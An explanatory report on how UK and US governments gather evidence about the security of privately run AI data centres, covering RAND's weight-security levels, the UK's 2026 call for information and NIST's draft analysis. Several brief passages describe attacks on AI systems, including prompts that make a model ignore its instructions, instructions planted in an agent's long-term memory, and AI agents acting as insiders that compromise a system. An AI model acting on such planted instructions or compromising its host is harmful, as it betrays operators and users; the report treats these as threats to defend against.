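# How governments assess the security of privately operated AI compute

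## What AI compute security is and what governments cannot see

AI compute is the equipment companies use to train and run AI models. It consists of accelerators (chips designed for the arithmetic that models need), the servers that hold them, and the networks, storage and control software that make thousands of accelerators work as one machine. AI compute security means protecting that equipment, and everything on it, from theft, tampering and disruption. Private companies own most of the large clusters, so a government that wants to set security requirements for those clusters must first find out what protection they already have.

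Compute security is about the machines that AI runs on and the buildings around them, whereas much government work on AI is about how models behave, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon or mislead its users. The two subjects are connected because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who steals a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing.

### Inside an AI cluster

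*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2026, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains servers that each hold many accelerators, with fast memory stacked beside each chip. One kind of link connects the accelerators within a rack, and another connects the racks. The storage zone holds training data and saved copies of models. Users' requests enter through the access zone, where a gateway passes them to the right servers. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor the other three zones.

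Data centre operators manage servers partly through baseboard management controllers, small processors on each server's motherboard. These can restart the machine, change how it boots and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. An intruder who takes control of one operates at a level below ordinary security software, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove the intruder. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Their draft does not cover fences, power, cooling or staff, which NIST is treating separately.

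### The assets at risk

Most of the attention goes to model weights, the trained numbers that encode what a model can do. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are valuable because they are the product of all the expensive steps in AI development and are cheap to run afterwards. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 100 experts. RAND used an estimate that running one cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The file for a leading model is several terabytes, which helps the defender a little because a transfer of that size is easier to notice or slow down.

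A shared cluster also holds the data of everyone who rents time on it. In February 2026 an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples of what it said were files from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients. The full set allegedly exceeded 10 petabytes, and the samples included documents marked secret. Yee (2026), in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, reported that CNN could not verify where the files came from. Experts who had looked at the samples thought they were genuine, and some said the intruder had apparently extracted data for months without being noticed. The Tianjin centre belongs to the state, but commercial clouds also keep many customers' data behind one set of defences.

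An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. Changing a system's configuration (its settings, its firmware or the weights it loads) can make it behave in ways its owner never approved. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which tampering with an accelerator's memory badly damaged a model's accuracy. The remaining asset is continuity of service. One server's failure can halt a weeks-long training run, and anyone with access to the power or cooling systems can cause greater disruption. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information to industry and researchers, covers all of these and adds the newer danger that autonomous AI agents working inside a system may compromise it.

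A rival can copy a model without a break-in through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Guards and locked racks don't help because the weights never leave the building. The defence is to log queries at the gateway and look for suspicious patterns.

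### Who looks after what

Four kinds of company help protect a cluster, and one firm may fill several of these roles. The developer trains the model and usually owns the weights. A cloud provider runs the servers and rents them out, often to many customers at once. The data centre owner supplies the building, guards, power and cooling. The chip vendor designs the accelerators and writes their firmware. Google does nearly all of this for its own models, while other developers rent much of what they use. The operator is the company that runs the data centre or cloud, and it may not have helped develop the model.

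Guo and Tomlinson illustrate the difficulty with a small fault in which two customers use the same accelerator one after the other. Nothing properly wipes the chip's memory in between, so the second customer can read data the first left behind. The cause might lie in the vendor's driver or the cloud provider's software. The customer whose data leaked can inspect neither, and the building's owner has no reason to know that anything happened.

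They call the wider problem a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator wants protection from malicious code that tenants might run. These aims conflict because an operator that inspects its tenants' work closely enough to catch malicious code may also see data and weights that the tenants want to hide. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data and weights during processing, is one proposed solution. As a result of this conflict, no single company can answer every question a government has about a cluster. The UK sent its call to eight kinds of organisation, including model developers, chip makers and universities.

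### RAND's five security levels

A cluster's security depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
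| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
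| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND listed 38 ways to steal the weights, including bribery and armed break-ins, and strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. An attacker could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server, even if every other copy is well protected.

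RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, though people now quote the levels as if they were measurements. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the method to research ideas, some of which an employee can give away in a short conversation, but a government still cannot learn from an SL3 rating whether a cluster keeps customers' data separate or can withstand an attack on its cooling.

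Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's definition of SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They caution that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025, no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed, although RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered.

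On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times gave a more specific figure, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the story relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. In the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company disputes the rating. Anthropic said that defence against state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said that it uses multiple layers of protection. The figure is plausible, since it matches what some developers have promised, but the fact that it reached the public through anonymous sources in a newspaper suggests that official knowledge is limited.

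### What each side knows

Companies know which employees can access their model weights, what their last penetration test found and which intrusions they have caught. They keep most of this private, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing a description of their defences would help attackers plan around them.

Intelligence agencies know more about the attackers than AI developers do, because developers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-grade state operations they knew of had never become public. Anyone who estimates the danger from published incidents will therefore set it too low, especially for the most capable states. Some intrusions are unknown to both agencies and developers. According to RAND, most advanced,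 persistent intrusions run for years before anyone discovers them, so a company can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about whether an attacker is inside its systems.

The gap is hard for either side to close. The UK asked for unclassified, high-level answers and told respondents to leave out sensitive security details, so its request could not collect the most useful facts about a company's weak points. The agencies can publish conclusions, as the US ones did about distillation, but they often have to withhold the evidence to protect its source. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among all the measures they considered. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular,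 a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, but does not name information sharing as one of them.

Governments also divide what they know among several bodies. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes AI policy. The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, mainly tests what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending their systems and belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it can learn something about both defenders and attackers. The three now run a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure.

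American arrangements are looser, and the body that writes guidance for AI data centres is separate from the one that watches foreign hackers. NIST writes security standards and guidelines, which federal agencies follow and private companies may adopt. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works with developers, and one of the two people who wrote the data centre draft came from there. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure defend themselves.

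### The risks of acting early and of waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting on thin evidence may lead to measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed. They are writing about general-purpose AI as a whole, but the dilemma is unusually severe for compute.

A government that needs rules quickly would probably use existing standards, but Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established standards specific to AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions about architecture and visibility in general standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's frameworks, break down for AI. Under rules built on these standards, companies could document compliance without making their accelerators much more secure. Requiring a promising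 new technology instead is also risky, because it may not be ready. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND added that it was not ready for production use. If a law had required it that year, companies could not yet have run it at scale.

Delay is a problem because much of the protection is physical. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. SL4 may change how companies set up these sites, SL5 requires rethinking how they build them, and some of the measures take years. Every site that opens in the meantime will need alterations later or will stay at a lower security level, which is why the UK asked what operators can retrofit and what they must build in from the start.

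A government can repeal a bad rule, even if the money spent complying with it is gone, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights. This difference between the two mistakes is a reason to gather evidence quickly, starting with the questions whose answers affect chips and buildings.

### How a government can find out

Seven methods are open to it:

- It can issue a call for information (in the US, a request for information, or RFI), inviting anyone with relevant knowledge to write in before it has proposed a measure.
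- It can publish a draft and ask for comments, which in the UK usually takes the form of a consultation.
- It can run a technical pilot, a time-limited trial of a security method against measures of success that it sets beforehand.
- It can inspect a site itself or have outside auditors do so.
- It can collect incident reports from companies after something has gone wrong.
- It can sign a partnership agreement, under which government and company share money, staff, access or information for a common purpose.
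- It can use an information power, a legal power to make a company hand over information, with a penalty for refusal.

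## The UK's 2026 call for information on secure AI infrastructure

On 29 January 2026 the UK government issued a call for information, asking industry and researchers how to protect the computing infrastructure that companies use to develop and run advanced AI. Responses were due by 28 February. DSIT, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC sponsored the call and planned to use the responses to refine the priorities of their joint research programme and to shape technical pilots in a controlled environment.

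### What the government asked

The questions covered two areas. The first was how organisations assess and manage risks to model weights, sensitive data and system configurations. Officials asked which threats matter most, where present defences fall short and how practice changes as clusters grow.

The second area was technology that could improve protection. For each suggestion, officials asked how mature it was, when operators could realistically deploy it, how much it would cost, how much it would reduce performance, and what evidence would give people confidence in it. They also asked where the UK already had strong capability and where it might need foreign partners.

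The call also included a few questions about market viability: who would buy stronger protection, how much risk those buyers would accept and how much investment the threat justifies. If a security method works but no operator will pay for it, the government has to subsidise it, require it or do without it.

The programme's initial list of research areas had eight entries:

- commodity cross-domain solutions for AI (controlled links between systems of different trust levels)
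- trusted computing foundations for AI
- digital rights management approaches for protecting models
- verifiable confidential compute
- advanced cryptography
- protective monitoring for AI system interconnects
- observability and telemetry for AI systems
- adversarial machine learning defence

Nearly all of this is about machines and the data on them. Only the last entry comes close to addressing how models behave, and even that entry is about the risk that a model's answers could leak information about its weights or training data.

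The government invited replies from AI companies, including model developers, and from data centre operators and cloud providers. It also invited makers of servers and networking equipment, cybersecurity firms, the semiconductor industry, cryptography specialists, suppliers of cross-domain systems, and universities, research institutes and startups. Only the AI companies, data centre operators and cloud providers own the weights or run the clusters. Most of the others would supply parts of a more secure cluster, so the invitation itself was weighted towards sellers.

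### How the design affected the answers

Open questions are useful for finding problems that officials did not know to ask about, but the answers are hard to count because each respondent chooses which parts to address. A few weeks earlier, DSIT had used a questionnaire instead. *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* (2025) describes a 20-minute survey of UK cyber security businesses, which closed on 23 January 2026 and which DSIT planned to use to map the market. A questionnaire lets officials report what share of firms gave each answer, but it only covers questions written in advance.

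The call included a checklist that could make replies easier to compare. Officials asked respondents to label each proposal as a concept, a prototype or deployable today, and to give its timeline, overheads, dependencies and a way of testing it. The checklist was optional, and none of the three replies now public uses the labels.

Replies were limited to five pages, plus optional annexes. The limit saves reading time and makes it easier for small companies to reply. Five pages is enough for specialists in a single technology, but a respondent who tried to cover all eight research areas would have little more than half a page for each, even without discussing threats or markets. A company that runs a whole cluster knows how the parts interact, which officials would find hardest to learn elsewhere, but it would have to leave most of that out or put it in an annex.

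The rule against classified or sensitive detail probably kept more information from the government. An operator could write that it worries about stolen administrator passwords, but not that an intruder used one last year or which systems the intruder reached. Officials also cannot easily tell whether a respondent was vague to follow the instructions or to hide something. However, the government also asked respondents for a contact and whether they would talk further, and the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, can discuss things that nobody would put in an email to DSIT. The replies may therefore have been most useful for deciding whom to meet.

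Companies also had reason to be careful because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request material that a public body holds. The government told respondents to mark commercially sensitive passages and explain why they were sensitive. The Act has exemptions for such material, but marking a passage does not guarantee an exemption, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to leave out anything it did not want published.

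A month is also a short time for a company whose lawyers, security staff and public affairs team must all approve a letter to a government. The deadline favoured organisations with a policy department and existing text to reuse. All three public replies are dated in the last two days of the response period.

The government stated twice that it was offering no money or contract. Respondents therefore had less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to reply. Suppliers still had an indirect motive, because the replies would help shape the pilots and a successful government trial is good advertising. Operators had less to gain, since replying would take staff time and carry some risk of disclosure, and might lead to a stricter rule.

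The government said it "may" publish a short, unattributed summary of themes. Anonymity probably makes some companies franker, but it also hides their interests from everyone outside government. If the summary reported wide support for confidential computing, readers would need to know whether it came from companies that sell the technology or those that would have to run it. Reporting how many respondents of each type held a view would mostly solve this without naming anyone. US agencies often post replies on a public docket instead, where competitors can read and dispute them.

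### The public replies

Three organisations have published their replies online: an industry group for confidential computing and two security companies. No model developer, cloud provider, university or think tank appears to have done so, though some may well have replied privately. The public replies are therefore a poor guide to who responded, because security companies benefit from publishing advice that also serves as marketing, while developers have good reasons to keep their worries private.

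The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) sent the most technical of the three responses. It is a Linux Foundation project whose members include chip makers and cloud companies that sell confidential computing technology. Its main argument is that there is a "trust gap" between a model's owner and the company whose machines run it. Ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders away from the model's weights, but the provider's own administrators can often still reach them, as can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. Providers usually address this risk with contracts and certifications. The consortium objects that neither can prove what a machine is doing while it runs, and it wants designers to assume that the infrastructure is untrusted.

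Under the remedy it proposes, the model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. The cloud server sets up a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the processor shields from the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators. The server then produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. If the evidence matches the owner's policy, the module releases the key and the server decrypts the weights inside the shielded region. If someone has altered the software, the module does not release the key, and the server cannot decrypt its copy of the weights.

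The consortium would protect users' prompts in much the same way. A user's device would check the server's attestation, then encrypt the prompt so that only the shielded region could decrypt it. The consortium also recommends post-quantum cryptography, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a quantum computer able to break it. For AI agents, it recommends isolated environments and cryptographic identities tied to their code. It also wants operators to scan agents' long-term memory, since an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect much later, when ordinary monitoring is unlikely to connect the two events.

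It covered five of the eight research areas, leaving out cross-domain solutions, interconnect monitoring and telemetry. Its most specific request was for research on a common format for attestation reports, so that a model owner could check evidence from AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware in the same way. It named defence, healthcare, the public sector and owners of valuable models as the likely customers, and said that regulation increasingly drives adoption. It did not say how much risk those customers would accept or how much anyone should invest.

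The government had also asked about costs, performance overheads and timelines, but the consortium gave no figures for any of them. It had room to include them, since its five-page reply repeats several passages almost word for word. The omission matters more than it would in most replies because RAND had judged the technology not ready for production use in 2024, and a DSIT official could not tell from the reply how far it had come since.

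The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) argued that protecting model weights will not be enough if attackers can take over the accounts and software around them. It reported that abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of cloud incidents. Intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they entered, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If those times hold for AI clusters, a defence that depends on a person reading an alert will often be too late.

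The figures come from the company's annual threat report, published four days earlier, and describe attacks on organisations in general. CrowdStrike also cited an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled actors", but that figure measures attackers' use of AI, not the frequency of attacks on AI clusters. Its recommendations included constant checks on every user and machine, tools that detect stolen identities, central collection of security logs, and a new class of product called AI detection and response. CrowdStrike sells products for all of these. It also opposed laws that require data to stay within a country, arguing that good security tools need a global view, which is how its own service works.

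HackerOne's three-page *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) recommends AI red teaming (paying outsiders to attack a system before criminals do), channels through which outsiders can report flaws, bounties for the people who find them, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. HackerOne sells the first three as services and has written a template for the fourth. It makes the fair point that one-off tests go out of date as systems change, which applies to clusters as much as to models. But most of the response concerns how models behave. The threats it lists include jailbreaks and the bypassing of safety guardrails, and its main example of success is a contest in which researchers looked for bias in Twitter's algorithms. It does not mention accelerators, firmware or the links between servers.

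Other companies may have preferred to speak through their trade association. techUK, which represents British technology companies, announced the call to its members on the day it opened, in *Government seeks views on opportunities and challenges in secure AI infrastructure* (2026). Its fuller summary is for members only. On 17 February it held a one-hour online session to collect their views. According to techUK's *Member roundtable* (2026), the agenda covered current risks and defences, dependencies, assurance, barriers to adoption and DSIT's wider approach. techUK does not appear to have published an account of the discussion. A session like this lets a company raise a complaint without putting its name to it, but once the association has merged its members' views, officials may not be able to tell which company has the problem.

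### Weighing evidence from sellers

Each of the three respondents pointed to an important weakness in the layer that it or its members sell protection for. All three may be right, since companies tend to build products for problems they know well, and RAND's experts also favoured confidential computing. But counting recommendations would be a poor way for officials to set priorities, because the number of replies favouring a technology depends partly on how many firms sell it. A serious weakness with no commercial remedy could attract no replies.

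The consortium's admissions about the limits of these protections deserve more weight, because a seller has little reason to invent them. It conceded that confidential computing cannot fully prevent someone from extracting a model through its public interface, and that isolating an agent does not stop an attacker from poisoning its memory. It also warned that data paths through accelerators may not be fully protected, so secrets could leak through logs and debugging tools. These admissions also give officials specific problems to investigate.

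Two of the replies conflict in a way that neither respondent discusses, which is a case of Guo and Tomlinson's trust dilemma. The consortium wants to stop the operator from seeing inside a customer's workload, while CrowdStrike wants detailed monitoring across the whole system, including data access and the model's behaviour. The proposals may be compatible if the monitoring runs inside the protected environment, but someone would have to build that and measure how well it performs. Written replies cannot settle whether the proposals are compatible, particularly when respondents do not have to answer each other.

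Such replies are good evidence that a technology exists. The consortium pointed to open-source implementations, including Confidential Containers, which officials can download and examine. The replies are also a reasonable starting point for identifying barriers. The consortium complained of incompatible attestation reports, HackerOne of legal uncertainty for researchers and CrowdStrike of data localisation. Each respondent would benefit if the government removed the barrier it described, so officials would want to hear from customers and operators before acting. Claims about cost would need similar checking, though none of the three gave cost figures.

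Officials cannot learn from the replies how secure any particular site is. A company may own excellent equipment but configure it badly without realising it. The UK had few routine checks against which to compare a company's account. In October 2025, an MP asked whether OpenAI's UK data storage would face regular government security audits. In *OpenAI*, a written answer to Parliament, DSIT junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) pointed to oversight that the government expected to create through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was not yet law when the call went out three months later.

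The lack of a reply is even harder to interpret. A developer might not have replied because its defences are weak, its lawyers objected, its security team was busy or it already talks to the NCSC. Officials who send a questionnaire to a known list of companies can calculate how many failed to answer and look for a pattern among them, but an open call has no such list. The government also did not ask respondents how much compute they run, so even a hundred replies would not show what proportion of the UK's AI compute they represent.

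### What had followed by December 2026

More than nine months after the deadline, the government does not appear to have published a summary of the replies, a revised list of research areas or the name of any pilot under the programme. In May, its web page for the call still showed no update since the launch. AISI listed dozens of new posts between then and late October, mostly on tests of models, and none announced results from the call. The government had said only that it might publish a summary, so it has broken no commitment. After an earlier call for views on the cyber security of AI, it presented its *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) to Parliament.

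In another written answer in June, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied to a question about data poisoning, model manipulation and compromised software supply chains. The minister described AISI's studies, a code of practice and a European standard, but did not mention the joint programme or the call.

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, includes the most closely related funding, £18 million for research and development in hardware security. The money is meant to help turn laboratory work on subjects such as memory security into commercial products. Some of it could support the trusted computing that the call asked about, but the plan presents it as support for the British chip industry, and its description of the scheme does not link it to the call.

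The government announced larger sums on 24 October, before its budget. The package gave AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also reports £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to strengthen defences, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Neither outlet reported a separate sum for secure AI infrastructure. AISI could spend part of its new money on the programme, although the stated purpose is its testing and research. Narayan had set out further plans in a speech on 12 October, including work on containing incidents caused by AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* does not mention the programme among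 those plans.

In the meantime, DSIT, the call's lead sponsor, had ceased to exist. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, announced that other departments would take over its work. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. SC Media UK reported that cyber security policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The NCSC remained in GCHQ. The work that three bodies had planned together is therefore now spread across at least three parts of government, and there appears to be no public announcement of which one leads it.

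Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* quotes a letter in which the heads of techUK and the Startup Coalition warned that breaking up DSIT would slow its work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, predicted uncertainty and a loss of focus. The reorganisation could plausibly have caused delay since July, but it cannot explain the nearly five months before that, when DSIT still existed and had the replies.

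Officials may still have made good use of the replies. They could have dropped a weak research idea, arranged private meetings or started a pilot without announcing it, and any of these would justify the modest cost of the exercise. But results that stay inside government do not help the companies now designing data centres. These companies did not ask for this secrecy in the three public replies. A short summary of the protections operators must build in from the start would still be useful to them while they can change their plans.

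## US requests for comment and the draft analysis of AI data centre security

The US government often gathers technical evidence by publishing questions or a draft for public comment and then revising its text. It is now doing this for AI data centres. The work began with the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. One of its more than 90 recommendations was to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The White House assigned this jointly to the defence department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, and told them to work with industry.

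NIST (2026) outlined its plan in March 2026, in slides for its outside advisory committee. It would hold a workshop to hear from industry, identify where existing data centre standards fall short for AI, and draft a baseline standard with additions for higher security. It would then publish an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Staff would also weigh security against construction delays, operational friction and the ease of later upgrades.

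In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, published its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security*. It asked open questions about the industry's markets, supply chains and data security in general. NIST instead asked for comments on a draft text, Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239, which it published on 27 July 2026 with a comment deadline of 25 September.

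### A comparison with scientific supercomputers

The draft builds on earlier NIST work on the supercomputers that researchers use for large simulations. In 2024 Guo and co-authors described the parts of these supercomputers and the threats to each part. NIST then published a security overlay, which it says the supercomputing community received well. Guo and Tomlinson want to follow the same two steps for AI data centres, and their draft is the first step.

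Supercomputers are a reasonable starting point for the analysis. Like AI data centres, they use fast networks to make thousands of processors work on one problem, and they divide into the same four zones. Most of the draft's first half describes what changes in each zone when the machine runs AI.

| Zone | Scientific supercomputer | AI data centre | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Runs simulations, usually in high-precision arithmetic | Packs in accelerators that use faster, less precise arithmetic and may serve several customers at once | One customer may reach another's data or the machine underneath |
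| Storage | Relies on fast file systems for very large datasets | Relies on object storage (items filed by ID, without folders) and often exchanges data with outside systems | More ways to poison training data or remove data |
| Access | Lets researchers and administrators log in | Also runs a gateway for requests from outside users and applications | Requests meant to copy a model, manipulate it or use up its capacity |
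| Management | Schedules jobs, and configures and monitors machines | Does the same with much more logging and compliance checking | The volume and speed of activity make intruders harder to spot |

The access zone differs most between a supercomputer and an AI data centre. A supercomputer's users are mainly researchers with accounts, whereas an AI data centre may answer requests from the public all day. Its models may also fetch documents from other organisations' systems before answering, and each connection, whether to a user or to another system, gives an attacker another way in.

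Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centres can also be far larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers, and that hardware in the new centres fails daily or even hourly. Security teams therefore have to distinguish intrusions from frequent ordinary faults.

The comparison with supercomputing centres is weaker for commercial relationships. These centres have many users, but they seldom rent machines to a company whose most valuable asset is a file that the centre's staff could copy. The draft discusses this problem under its "trust dilemma" but describes remedies only briefly.

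### Threats and remedies in the draft

Guo and Tomlinson sort the threats under 14 headings. Several arise because customers share machines. Their jobs often run in containers or virtual machines, which are software partitions on the same hardware. An attacker who breaks out of one can reach the host machine or another customer's memory.

Some of the threats do not involve an attacker. In silent data corruption, a defective chip that passed its factory tests returns wrong results without reporting an error. This could produce a badly trained model, and an operator might struggle to tell the fault from sabotage. Google looks for such chips using software checks, hardware screening and redundancy.

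Training a model across several sites adds a risk that guarding the buildings cannot remove, because an attacker could try to intercept or alter the traffic between sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. Attackers can also get in through outside software. In December 2022 they slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. The draft also counts AI agents as potential insiders, because they can act on their own with access that an employee might have.

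One heading covers malicious prompts, including those that make a model ignore its instructions. These mostly concern how models behave, but Guo and Tomlinson include them because the data centre's gateway can filter and log prompts and answers.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- stronger protection and monitoring of the gateway
- extensive logging of who uses which data and models
- "zero trust", meaning that the system checks every request even when it comes from inside, combined with hardware that verifies software before it runs and shields data in use
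- human approval for consequential actions, such as putting a new model into service
- ways to recover from failed hardware without restarting a whole training run
- security and testing designed in from the start

All of this is sensible, but it is too general to assess an operator against. For instance, the draft mentions that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data passes through their gateways. That would slow the theft of model weights, and RAND lists hardware limits of this kind at SL4. Guo and Tomlinson do not suggest a rate or say which centres should have a limit. They also do not say which attackers an operator should be able to stop, which makes the list of defences hard to judge.

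The draft is also limited as evidence about the state of security. It draws on published research, company documents and NIST's earlier work, and reports no survey or inspection of working sites. It describes how an attacker could get into a typical AI data centre, but not how many operators are vulnerable to such an attack. That is reasonable for a document that NIST describes as groundwork, but officials still lack information about real sites, which the UK's call was also unlikely to provide.

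### What the draft leaves out

The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST has left the security of the site, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related initiative.

The division between the two documents is unclear in places. Guo and Tomlinson exclude the supply chain and personnel from their scope, but two of their 14 threat headings are supply chain attacks and insiders. They propose few remedies specific to either. Operators cannot tell from the draft whether NIST will eventually expect them to vet a supplier's firmware under this document or the other one.

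NIST has published its analysis of computing systems, which operators can update most easily, but has not yet published its analysis of buildings and power systems, which are hard to change once built. It probably started with computing because it could build on the earlier supercomputer work. The published analysis offers little help to companies choosing sites in 2026.

### The July workshop and the comments

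NIST held an online workshop on 22 and 23 July. According to its event page, *Securing AI Data Center*, the purpose was to hear the community's needs and discuss future standards. The defence department's supercomputing programme helped organise it, and an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks.

The programme covered more than the draft. The agenda from NIST (2026) includes a talk by RAND on an "SL3 Standard", which suggests that RAND is formalising at least one of its security levels. The SL5 Task Force presented an overlay for data centres that could resist the most capable states. Tom Green of the University of Bristol described applying an assessment framework from the UK's NCSC to an AI supercomputer. Another session covered construction, cooling and physical security, and participants could join discussion groups on facilities or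 supply chains.

Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Qualcomm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and CrowdStrike supplied speakers, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta did not. Staff from those five may have attended, and NIST had planned separate listening sessions with AI companies, but the public programme leaned towards suppliers and the supercomputing world. Three of the session or discussion group chairs, Lowell Wofford, Rickey Gregg and Erik Deumens, had co-written NIST's 2024 supercomputer analysis with Guo. They know that field well but were unlikely to question whether a supercomputer was the right model for an AI data centre, though Wofford, who now works for Amazon, gave a talk comparing security practices in supercomputing and AI.

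Guo presented the analysis on the first day of the workshop, and NIST published the draft the following Monday, so participants' remarks could hardly have changed it. Any influence they had will appear in the revision.

By early December, NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a revised draft, though ten weeks is not long for this kind of work. It has already published a summary of a workshop on another Action Plan task, improving the response to AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the workshop drew more than 400 participants and that NIST plans to revise its existing guidance. A similar summary for data centres would let people who missed the July discussions see what operators had said.

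### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

The Foundation for American Innovation published its paper on 25 February 2026, five months before NIST's draft. NIST had said in its March slides that it would analyse where existing data centre standards fall short for AI, but Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with supercomputers. The foundation's paper is closer to NIST's plan because it examines the standards themselves, including SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of controls, and SOC 2, a common basis for audits of technology companies.

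The draft analysis found that the security standards it reviewed work in the environments they were designed for, where the important traffic passes in and out of the data centre and a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, however, most traffic moves between accelerators, on networks that have no equivalent inspection point. The standards also lack names for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. Developers and operators must therefore either treat a cluster like an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent way to assess the result.

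Both documents find that AI data centres lack standards of their own, and both identify the management systems and firmware as places where an intruder would be especially dangerous. Both also favour adapting existing controls, but the think tank is more specific about how. It would start from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and record where AI hardware needs something different. In the meantime, it wants operators to isolate the management network and treat it as one of their most sensitive systems.

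The think tank considered only data centres with one owner and one tenant that are dedicated to training leading models, while NIST included shared clouds and the gateways that serve users. Conflicts between tenants and operators, a major concern for NIST, therefore hardly arise in the think tank's paper. But the paper does cover physical security and emanations, the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off and that a well-equipped spy can sometimes read.

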